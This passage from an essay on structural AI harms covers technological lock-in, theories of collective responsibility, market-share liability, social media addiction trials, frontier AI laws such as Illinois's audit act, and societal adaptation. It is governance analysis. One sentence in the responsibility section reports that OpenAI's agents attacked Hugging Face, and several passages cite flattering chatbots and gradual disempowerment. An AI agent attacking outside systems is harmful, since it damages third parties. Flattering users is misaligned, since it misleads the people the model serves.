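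Jedlička describes how technologies become hard to change as people get used to them, companies invest in them, and everyone needs to stay compatible with everyone else. The choice that becomes fixed isn't necessarily the best one, and a fairly small event can decide it. Before the Civil War, the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges, and the Union's victory sped up the adoption of a single standard. He suggests that early decisions about training data, safety training and open weights could have equally lasting effects on later AI systems.

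Collingridge's dilemma assumes that there is an early chance to act on a technology's harms. When harm is delayed, people don't know that they need to take that chance. They eventually lose it as they come to depend on the technology, which can happen quickly or slowly, however long the harm takes to appear. If a factory's waste is poisoning a village, the owner can close the pipe as soon as doctors identify the poison, which would protect the next generation but not the people who are already ill. A city built around the car can't so easily return to the streets it had in 1905, even though people now know that exhaust is harmful.

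AI harms also differ in how easily they can be reversed. Anthropic can replace a model that flatters its users, but nobody can recall a model with the same fault once its weights are openly released. Employers can drop a hiring model within months, unless they have dismissed everyone who knew how to interview. Gradual disempowerment would be much harder to reverse, because people would lose the power to change course while they waited for evidence. Waiting until the harm is certain is therefore much riskier with gradual disempowerment than with a hiring model.

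## Harm for which no single agent is responsible

When many people contribute to a harm, somebody may still deserve blame for it, and somebody could often have prevented it. Under Premise 6, nobody is responsible for structural harms. This is usually true in the sense that no one agent caused the harm alone. But courts can make companies pay for an injury that nobody can trace to any one of them, though the best-known method would suit few AI harms.

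### Three claims about responsibility

"No one is responsible" can mean that no one agent caused the harm alone, that no one is to blame, or that no one could have prevented it. Suppose a bridge can carry ten tonnes, and a sign tells lorries to cross one at a time. Two impatient drivers ignore the sign and cross together in six-tonne lorries, and the bridge collapses. Neither lorry would have broken it alone. Both drivers are still to blame, and either could have prevented the collapse by waiting.

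Small changes to the story separate blame from prevention as well.

| What happens | Did one driver cause the collapse alone? | Who is to blame? | Who could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drivers ignore the sign | No | Both drivers | Either driver, or the council with a barrier |
| Three drivers ignore the sign | No | All three drivers | No driver alone, but the council with a barrier |
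| A storm blows the sign away, and two drivers cross a minute later | No | Probably nobody | Either driver, had he known, or the council with a barrier |

When three lorries cross the bridge and it falls, each driver can truthfully say that the other two would have brought it down without him. This is a poor excuse, because accepting it would mean that nobody is to blame even though all three drivers were reckless. The case passes the one-agent test only if the council counts as an agent along with the drivers.

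Dafoe remarks that it is hard to fault any one individual or group for negligence or malice. That remark is about blame, but his question about where to intervene depends on who could prevent the harm, and an innocent party may be best placed to do so.

### The problem of many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

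Thompson preferred to assign responsibility by asking what each person did, knew and could have done. He was dissatisfied with the common answer of holding whoever is at the top responsible, since a minister may have known nothing about a decision her subordinates made. Holding the whole group responsible, another common answer, also dissatisfied him because it treats the official who pushed for a bad policy like the one who argued against it. He didn't think officials could clear themselves by showing that somebody else would have done the same in their place.

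That last point matters for AI because premise 4 can sound like an excuse. A company that releases a dangerous model may be to blame even if a competitor would soon have released one just like it.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six known patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also left out physical safety locks that its older machines had. The machine displayed error messages so often that hospital staff got used to continuing despite them.

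Nissenbaum described three barriers to accountability besides many hands. People treat bugs as a fact of life, so they don't ask who should have found them. They also blame the computer. And companies claim ownership of their software while refusing liability for what it does. She thought people could lower all these barriers. She recommended clearer standards of care for people who write software, and strict liability for some kinds of software, meaning that the producer pays for the harm a defect causes even if the producer wasn't negligent.

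*No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic about AI. It lists nine conditions under which accountability "cannot be achieved". One is that responsibility spreads through an organisation's teams and levels, and then among suppliers, the companies that deploy a system, and its users. AI agents add to this. They can start further agents, models learn from other models, and user feedback changes how the systems behave, so the chain of people to hold accountable keeps changing.

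The word "cannot" is too strong for many cases. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it may have been hard to say which agent or engineer mattered most, but OpenAI was running all the agents. Assigning responsibility would have been much harder if the agents had belonged to a dozen companies. Another of the nine conditions includes the ways people shift blame onto one another, and a law can make blame-shifting less rewarding by specifying in advance who has to pay.

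### The harmless torturers

Thompson's officials each did something noticeable, but in diffuse harm a person's contribution may be too small for anyone to notice. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit tests whether such a contribution still counts by imagining a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain.

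The torturers then change their method. Each now presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

Parfit thought it absurd that the new method could make all thousand torturers innocent just because nobody notices the effect of any one torturer's act. He gave two reasons why each of them acts wrongly. Pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer may add a little to the suffering of a thousand people. Even if he doesn't, he knows that he and the others together cause severe pain, which Parfit thought enough to make joining in wrong.

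The point about tiny effects applies well to a large company. If an app's design makes each of 100 million users lose one minute of sleep a night, none of them will notice, but together they lose about 190 years of sleep each night.

Julia Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation, and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* (2015) raises a serious objection to arguments from group membership. Suppose that one torturer's button makes no difference, so the victims would suffer just as much if he stayed at home. The pain the group causes explains why the group should stop, but it doesn't explain what he would achieve by stopping. If he would achieve nothing, it is unclear why the victims' pain gives him a reason to stay away.

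One reply is that a customer might make a difference without knowing it. Suppose a company retrains a flattering chatbot each time 10,000 customers cancel. A customer who cancels has a one in 10,000 chance of triggering the change, and this small chance of a large effect could be reason enough to leave. But this reply works only if she has no idea how close the company is to its threshold. If she knows that only 50 people have ever cancelled, her cancellation will almost certainly make no difference.

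Nefsky's objection therefore weakens the case for blaming small contributors, at least where the effects come in large steps. It does little to excuse people with more control over the harm. Somebody rewired Parfit's machines so that one button worked all of them, and that person alone could have stopped a great deal of pain. Similarly, millions of AI users may each contribute a little to a harm through a system that one company designed.

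### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought blame was often the wrong response to structural injustice. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011, she tells the story of Sandy, a single mother who has to move out because a developer is converting her building. Sandy can't find a flat she can afford near her work, so she buys a car to widen the search, and then lacks the money for a deposit. She and her children may become homeless, although the landlords and agents she deals with have mostly obeyed the law and treated her decently.

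Under the liability model of responsibility, a wrongdoer is responsible for past actions. Young kept this model for cases where the wrongdoer can be identified. In her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, and they can meet that responsibility only by acting together.

How much each person should do depends on four considerations. The table applies them to the earlier example of ten employers who use the same hiring model and so reject the same qualified applicants.

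| Consideration | What it asks | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Who can influence the process? | The company that sells the model |
| Privilege | Who benefits from it, and could afford to change? | Employers that save money on recruitment |
| Interest | Who would gain from changing it? | The rejected applicants |
| Collective ability | Who is already organised and able to act together? | Unions and employers' associations |

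Young's model is useful for premise 6 because it gives people something to do even when nobody has done wrong. It is less helpful when the four considerations point to different people. The rejected applicants have the strongest interest in change but almost no power over the AI model, and few of them will know they have anything in common.

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to the book, objected that Young excused too much. Nussbaum thought that someone who has a responsibility to help change an unjust process, and a year later has done nothing, is at fault for that failure. If responsibility only looks forward, she can neglect it every year and never be at fault. Young feared that blame would make people argue about their guilt instead of acting. That may be a good reason not to voice blame, but it doesn't show that nobody is guilty.

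Nussbaum's objection is particularly relevant to delayed harm, because someone can become to blame for a harm that was initially nobody's fault. A company may reasonably fail to foresee that its chatbot will distort some users' beliefs. If its own researchers then report the problem and the company changes nothing for five years, its conduct begins to look reckless.

### A taxonomy based on accountability

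*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the harms that AI could do to a whole society by whose actions lead to them. Its taxonomy is a decision tree in which each answer either determines the type of harm or leads to another question.

| Question about the technology's creators | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating it? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
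| Did they expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation (if yes, Type 6: state weaponisation) |

Their real-world example of Type 1 is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People later stepped in and reversed the damage.

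The crash also illustrates how the three claims about responsibility differ. US market regulators reported later that year that the crash began when one large trader used an automated program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, without regard to price or time. The sale alone doesn't explain the crash, since other traders' algorithms passed the contracts back and forth. Whether the trader was to blame is debatable, but an exchange could interrupt the process. Prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too sharply.

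Critch and Russell also tell a story about an algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants, so innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them begin to steal. The police also use it, which leads them to suspect the unemployed, and each arrest makes the next prediction worse. Employers and police both rely on forecasts that their own decisions help make true.

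The tree's questions are only about creators, so none of them covers users like these. If one laboratory built the algorithm, the story might seem to belong under Type 2 or 3, but its harm would be just as hard to attribute to one agent. Critch and Russell describe Type 1 partly as a hedge, in case their other types leave something out.

Premise 6 is true of Type 1 almost by definition, since Type 1 contains only technologies that no group is primarily accountable for creating. But Critch and Russell still expect someone to be able to prevent the harm. They compare it to lead in food, which does damage over years even though no single meal contains enough for the eater to notice. Regulators responded by testing food. For AI, Critch and Russell also want one or more institutions to monitor how algorithms from different companies interact, because each company might not be able to see the pattern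 in its own records.

### Paying for harm that nobody can trace

Courts faced a similar problem long before modern AI. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California decided a case about DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell alleged that her mother had taken the drug while pregnant with her, and that she herself later developed a tumour. The cancer linked to DES takes at least ten or twelve years to appear in the daughters of women who took it. By then, Sindell couldn't find out which of about 200 manufacturers had made her mother's pills, so the trial court dismissed her claims.

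A plaintiff must normally show that the defendant's own product or conduct injured her. Sindell's lawyers relied on three exceptions, but the court found that none applied.

| Exception | Typical case | Why it did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative liability: each careless defendant must prove that he did not cause the harm | Two hunters fire towards a man, and a shot from one of them hits his eye | Both hunters were in court, but most makers of DES were not |
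| Concerted action: people who carry out a common plan share liability | Drivers take part in a drag race | Companies that copy one another's tests and marketing don't necessarily have a common plan |
| Industry-wide liability: companies that jointly control a risk share liability | Six companies make nearly all the blasting caps in the United States | DES had far more makers, and the government set many of their standards |

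By four votes to three, the court then created a new exception, market-share liability. It works as follows:

1. The defendants all made the product from an identical formula.
2. The plaintiff can't identify the maker of the one that injured her, through no fault of her own.
3. She sues companies that together had a substantial share of the market. An article the court cited had suggested 75 to 80 per cent, but the judges set no figure.
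4. Each company pays a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proves that it couldn't have made the product that injured her.

One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell's birth. She still had to prove the rest of her claims at trial, including that the companies were at fault.

The rule makes a company pay roughly the right total across many cases, although the amount it pays each woman is wrong. Suppose that 1,000 women each suffer a loss of $1 million, and one company had 30 per cent of the market. The company probably injured about 300 of them. Under the rule it pays $300,000 to each of the 1,000, or $300 million in total, which is about what it would owe if everyone knew whose pills each mother had taken.

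Justice Richardson, who dissented, objected that a company might have to pay even when it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. In the example, that would be true in 70 per cent of cases. He also complained that plaintiffs could choose their targets, and that nobody knew what a "substantial" share was. The majority answered that negligent companies, rather than an innocent plaintiff, should bear the loss, and that the companies had helped make proof impossible by selling a drug whose effects took years to appear.

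Whether AI could meet these conditions depends mostly on the requirement that the products share an identical formula. Equal doses of DES carried about the same risk whoever made them, so each company's sales were a fair measure of the harm it caused. AI models differ much more. Suppose two chatbots each have half the market, and one gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations while the other does so nine times. The more careful company causes a tenth of the harm but would pay half the damages. It would also save little by becoming even more careful. Pennsylvania's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to lead paint in 1997, partly because the products were not all equally harmful.

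A substantial share of the market would be easier to establish for AI, since few companies make the most capable models. But people harmed by AI would usually have trouble proving what caused the harm, rather than who made the product. Sindell said she knew which drug had injured her but not who had made it. Someone who has a breakdown after months of talking to a chatbot knows which company made the chatbot but may be unable to prove that it caused the breakdown. Market shares can't help her prove that, and they can't show whether AI or remote work deprived a graduate of her first job.

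The rule might fit a fraud in which a criminal imitates someone's voice using one of several nearly identical tools, all built on the same open-weight model, and the victim can't tell which one. A court would still have to decide whether the toolmakers were careless and whether the criminal's own choice relieved them of liability. But the rule would give each toolmaker a reason to mark the recordings its tool produces, because a company that could show its tool didn't make the fake would not have to pay.

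### The European directive that failed

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault and causation easier to prove. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that courts could have asked AI providers for evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed causation. This would have helped people harmed by a system whose workings they couldn't inspect. It would have done less for people harmed by many companies at once, because the presumption concerned the link between a particular defendant's fault and what an AI system did.

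The proposed AI liability directive never became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw it, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the US vice president, JD Vance, had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but that the directive's prospects were already poor. The European Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's progress summary, *AI liability directive*.

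Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, was among those who wanted to keep the proposed AI Liability Directive. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, replied that member states would have applied the rules "in different ways", Euronews (2025) reported. The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025. Claimants can still rely on national law and the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers defective software.

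### The social media trials

In the United States, thousands of people, school districts and public bodies have used existing law to sue social media companies over alleged harm to teenagers' mental health. The alleged harm builds up over years and has many possible causes. Several companies compete for the same teenagers' attention, and family, school and illness may also contribute.

The first of these cases to reach a jury concerned Kaley, a 20-year-old who said that the apps had got her addicted as a child and caused anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn of risks they knew about. It assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The jury awarded Kaley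 $6 million, half of it as punishment.

Meta's response was close to premise 6. It said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). But California negligence law requires a defendant's conduct to have been a substantial factor in the harm, not the only factor, so the jury could accept that Kaley had other troubles and still hold both companies liable.

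Her lawyers also focused on how the companies had designed their services, because far fewer people had shaped the design than had produced the posts and videos she saw. A lawsuit over a flattering chatbot could similarly focus on a training decision, such as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o.

The verdict is not yet final. A judge refused to overturn it in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July. Most of the later cases ended without a verdict, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) and CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. The table shows where the main cases stood in mid-November 2026.

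| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Kaley | $6 million from Meta and YouTube, under appeal; Snap and TikTok settled before the trial |
| R.K.C., the next young plaintiff | Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled; the plaintiff dropped the claims against Meta |
| S.J. and K.D.B., two teenagers | All four companies settled, Snap only two days before opening statements |
| The first school district chosen for trial | All the companies settled |
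| State attorneys general against Meta | Meta settled in August for up to about $18 billion and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers |
| New Mexico against Meta, over harm to children | A jury found Meta liable, and the penalties came to $942 million |

A settlement doesn't establish that a company caused the harm, since companies also settle to limit their legal costs, keep internal documents private and spare their executives from testifying. The one jury verdict in Los Angeles concerned a single woman, so it can't show how much social media has contributed to depression among teenagers in general. The 70–30 division of responsibility is a judgement that nobody could check by measurement.

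In *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, Morris cites a Bloomberg estimate that about 9,800 personal injury cases were still pending. Some of them depend on documents that only the companies hold. Clough (2026) reports in *Meta's 'Privilege Abuse' Warrants Sanctions, MDL Judge Told* that in November, plaintiffs in the federal cases asked a judge to penalise Meta for improperly withholding tens of thousands of documents. A harm that seems from outside to be nobody's fault may look different once a court can read what people inside the company knew.

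About $5 billion of Meta's payment under its agreement with the states depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. This gives the states a financial reason to pursue those companies, and it reduces the risk that Meta will make its apps less compulsive and then lose teenagers to a rival that hasn't.

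## Where to act when there is no last step to block

By this argument, intervention against structural harms has to move elsewhere in the causal chain. This is mostly right, though it often means acting on the same few AI companies at a different time. Millions of people may contribute to a harm while depending on a handful of producers, which governments can regulate. Where regulation fails, other people can still reduce the damage.

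### Regulating companies rather than models

A company that is careful alone may lose to its rivals in the AI race. A rule that covers every large developer reduces that risk, but lawmakers have to decide which companies it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would choose them by a feature such as their spending, as they explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

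Earlier bills mostly regulated particular models or uses. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 mathematical operations. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, although it could beat many frontier models at maths and coding. Regulators would also have had to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data. A law could instead name dangerous abilities directly, but that would give companies a reason not to look for them.

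Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, focused on how AI is used. Companies would have had to write a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI system that materially affected, for example, who gets a job. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this requirement could have applied to an employer that merely advertised a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. These documents might still have missed the harm from the ten employers' shared hiring model, because each employer would assess only its own use.

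A rule for companies can also cover conduct that has little to do with any particular model, such as guarding research secrets badly or quietly abolishing an internal safety committee. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a drugmaker's actions don't usually make a drug riskier once it has left the factory. They suggest that developers report at regular intervals and whenever they make a major decision, so that nobody has to define a "new" model or decide when deployment begins.

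This settles whom to regulate but not what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention possibilities ranging from publishing safety information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, but don't choose among them. A law built on their test could therefore be very strict or require almost nothing.

Critics of broad rules worry that large firms can afford to comply and small ones can't. A high spending threshold largely avoids this problem because start-ups fall below it. A large company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but the law can already treat companies under common control as one. Such an attempt would also be easy to spot because so few companies are near the threshold.

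The worry is more serious when companies need a licence to operate. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that entry requirements may favour established firms and that company-level governance can become a formality. They add that such governance works poorly for open-weight models and for harms for which many developers share responsibility.

US officials have also considered a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules under government supervision. A proposal on Lawfare would give the body's rules the force of law for every frontier developer, with a right of appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body, or that the body would stifle developers. The proposal relies on the body's internal structure and the supervising agency to prevent both, so much would depend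 on that agency's independence.

### The audit law in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the third state law of its kind, after those of California and New York, and the first to require yearly independent audits.

In the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It therefore combines a company test with the kind of model test that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise. The central duties fit together as follows:

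1. The company publishes a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.
2. It has to follow its own framework.
3. Each year, an auditor with no financial interest in the company checks whether it has complied. The auditor can see unredacted documents.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

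An audit of a whole year's conduct could reveal that managers repeatedly cut tests short, which a check on one model might not. But each company writes its own framework, so a company that followed its own weak rules could pass. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger sum is at most 0.6 per cent of the annual revenue of any company these duties cover.

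Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own commitments in the past two years, and no outside standard prevented this.

The Illinois law also covers few structural harms. It has changed the incentives of a whole industry, but mainly to prevent sudden disasters. Its definition of a catastrophic risk has the same threshold as California's SB 53 and covers only harm from a single incident. That would exclude a chatbot that slowly distorts many people's beliefs, as well as the shared hiring model.

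The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm thinks the three states' similar laws already amount to a national standard because developers operate in all three states, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. A large developer will probably find it easiest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so the laws could differ and still have much the same effect as a single standard.

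Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in one week in June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation while two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, were circulating a bipartisan draft. By August, Anthropic and Google had published blueprints too, and Congress was still weighing many measures (ARI, 2026).

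### Agreements on pace

An audit doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. The main efforts in 2026 to coordinate the pace of development created almost no legal duties. Neither the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" nor Amodei's September essay could bind a competitor. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

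On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). At the end of November, Amodei's "speed limits" were still a proposal for legislation, and Anthropic's 14-day wait was a voluntary trial.

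Such promises can still help if each company expects the others to keep theirs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought collective norms and institutions needed four things: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines, and credible punishment for crossing them. The accord lacks at least the punishment. Within a country, a legislature can punish violators, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the biggest obstacle there was usually regulators' lack of money and expertise. Countries have no authority above them to do the same.

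Military AI is an example of this difficulty. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expected the United States to build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries built them and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". If every country reasons this way, each may be willing to hold back but still fear that another will not.

Structural proposals can sound vague or politically hopeless. The vagueness is easier to fix, by replacing a goal like "reduce the race" with specific rules such as a billion-dollar threshold, a yearly audit and a 60-day wait. Political support is harder to get, although governments have sometimes agreed to restrict a profitable technology.

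### What the ozone treaty had that AI lacks

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers put these gases in fridges, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Hundreds of millions of people used the products, so persuading one family to give up its fridge would have made no measurable difference. The gases also stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the harm was delayed as well as diffuse.

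But only a small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone accounted for roughly a quarter of world output. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, required countries to cut production and consumption in stages. It defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, so governments could calculate it without tracking individual fridges. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out, with more time for developing countries and a fund to help them pay. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined.

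The table sets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's four conditions beside two others that helped with CFCs.

| Condition | CFCs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A shared definition of the problem | Scientists linked particular gases to ozone loss | Partly met: people agree more about cyberattacks than about gradual disempowerment |
| A clear line | Tonnes of each listed gas | Weakly met: spending and computing are only rough guides to danger |
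| Means of monitoring | Production and trade records, and air samples | Partly met: large data centres are visible, but what happens inside them is harder to check |
| Credible punishment | Trade restrictions | Possible within a country, weak between countries |
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies | Met for the most capable models, but less so as costs fall |
| Acceptable substitutes | Other refrigerants and propellants | Depends on the harm |

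The row on substitutes may matter most. A family wanted a cold fridge and didn't care which gas cooled it. Some AI harms are like this, because a company can replace a flattering chatbot with an honest one that does the same job. But when a company or an army gets its advantage from having a faster or more capable system, a safer substitute that lacks this advantage is much less attractive.

Anyone who wants to release another tonne of CFCs has to make or buy it, but open-weight models cost almost nothing to copy. A treaty on AI would therefore depend heavily on acting before the weights spread.

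The Montreal Protocol also shows that monitoring has to continue. Air samples showed that emissions of one banned CFC began rising again after 2012. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Monitoring AI would be harder, because nothing comparable to a gas in the air would reveal that a company had secretly trained a model.

### Reducing harm that gets through

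Regulating producers becomes harder as their number grows. In 2020, the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues therefore argue that society also needs to adapt, by reducing the harm that a given AI capability does once it has spread to a given extent. They describe three kinds of adaptation, each acting at a different step in the causal chain.

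| Kind | What it reduces | Against phishing | Against handing society's decisions to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Harmful use | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | Limit automation in high-stakes work until systems have proved trustworthy |
| Defence | The first harm, once the use occurs | Train staff to spot false emails, and require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files | Require human oversight of important decisions, and audit them |
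| Remedy | The wider impact, once the first harm occurs | Put misleading documents among the real ones | Remove harmful AI systems from critical roles, and share reports of failures |

Punishing criminals belongs under avoidance, because the threat has to work before the crime even though the penalty comes afterwards.

Adaptation can work when nobody intends harm. For example, people may hand decisions to AI in a process that resembles gradual disempowerment. Rules on human oversight could slow this process without anyone finding a culprit, but they may have to bind everyone because of competition.

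Narayanan and Kapoor, who wanted the main defences against phishing to be outside the model, argue more broadly for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Resilience means preparing to limit damage and recover from it. They are wary of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because this concentrates power and exposes many people to a fault in one model. The shared hiring model has that weakness. A government can regulate two suppliers more easily than two hundred, but with only two, the same mistake will harm many more people.

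Monitoring after release helps people decide what to adapt to. Goemans and colleagues explain that users can make a finished model more capable by giving it more time to think, better tools or restricted data. In one case, a small open-weight model performed about as well as larger reasoning models after researchers found a better way to combine its answers. Developers can't foresee every such discovery when they test a model before release.

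They suggest that developers watch public benchmarks, code-sharing sites and social media for new techniques, then retest models they have already released. Companies that rent out computing power could also look for signs of misuse, though privacy law, confidential business data and the cost of monitoring make this difficult. These measures would mainly catch dangerous abilities. For slow social harms, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that companies could be required to report aggregate statistics on how people use their systems. They admit that AI's part in a harm is often much harder to trace than the effect of smoking.

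### The shared hiring model, step by step

In the example of the ten employers, all ten use the same model, which wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified applicants. Someone could act at each step, and the choice of step would determine who bears the burden.

| Step | Who could act | What they could do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | The company that makes the model | Reduce its errors | Better data and more testing |
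| Diffusion | The same company, perhaps under a competition authority's rule | Tell each buyer how many of its rivals use the model | Lost sales |
| Use (avoidance) | One or two employers | Keep their own way of screening applicants | Less accurate hiring, if the model is better than their staff |
| First harm (defence) | All ten employers | Have a person review some of the rejections at random | Staff time |
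| Impact (remedy) | Government | Find and help people whom many employers have rejected | Public money, and some of the applicants' privacy |

Suppose each of the ten employers has a person review a random tenth of the model's rejections, and the reviewers independently accept 80 per cent of the qualified applicants they see. A qualified applicant whom the model has rejected then has a 92 per cent chance of rejection at each employer (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) and about a 43 per cent chance of rejection at all ten (0.92^10). Since the model rejects 20 per cent of qualified applicants, the share rejected by all ten falls from 20 per cent to 8.7 per cent.

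That is slightly better than halving the model's error rate, which would leave 10 per cent shut out. If the employers reviewed a quarter of the rejections, the share would fall to 2.1 per cent. An employer whose model rejects 800 applicants would review 80 of them in the first case and 200 in the second. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 13 hours in the first case and 33 in the second.

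An employer gains much less than the applicants do. Its own rate of wrong rejections falls only from 20 to 18.4 per cent when it reviews a tenth, so it may decide that the reviews aren't worth the time. A rule for all employers would solve this problem, although the applicants who benefit most would never learn that it helped them.

A single employer could achieve even more by screening independently again. The share of qualified applicants whom every employer rejects would fall to 4 per cent, so premise 4 fails here even though the harm looks structural. But another 16 per cent would have only one employer willing to hire them, which would leave them in a weak position to negotiate pay.

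### When adaptation would be too slow

People need time to adapt, and some harms may leave them too little. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that it took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and some damage may become permanent before a solution arrives. Their example is job losses that cause social instability, which would be harder to fix than the early stages of automation.

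Developers can give defenders a head start by releasing a model in stages, or by letting security teams use the strongest models to find and fix software flaws before criminals have equally capable ones. This works best when defenders can act quickly and the fix reaches everyone. A software company may be able to fix a flaw within days, but a hospital may need years to install backup power and replace old equipment.

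An irreversible harm may be impossible to remedy. After human extinction there would be nobody to compensate, and people who had lost all political power might be unable to order repairs. In such cases, only prevention, including checks before release, or a defence that stops the harm early would help. With slower harms, the Collingridge dilemma means governments may have to pay for options such as alternative suppliers before they know they need them.

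Ball and Ramakrishnan reach a similar difficulty from the opposite direction. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, rules for a few large developers would not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They would want massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, so they too rely on resilience.

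Goemans and colleagues mention a physical bottleneck that defenders can use. An attacker who gets biological advice from AI may still need to order genetic material from a laboratory, no matter how widely the advice spreads. US policy now requires federally funded researchers to buy this material from suppliers that screen their orders.

### Whom experts hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people give their judgements anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

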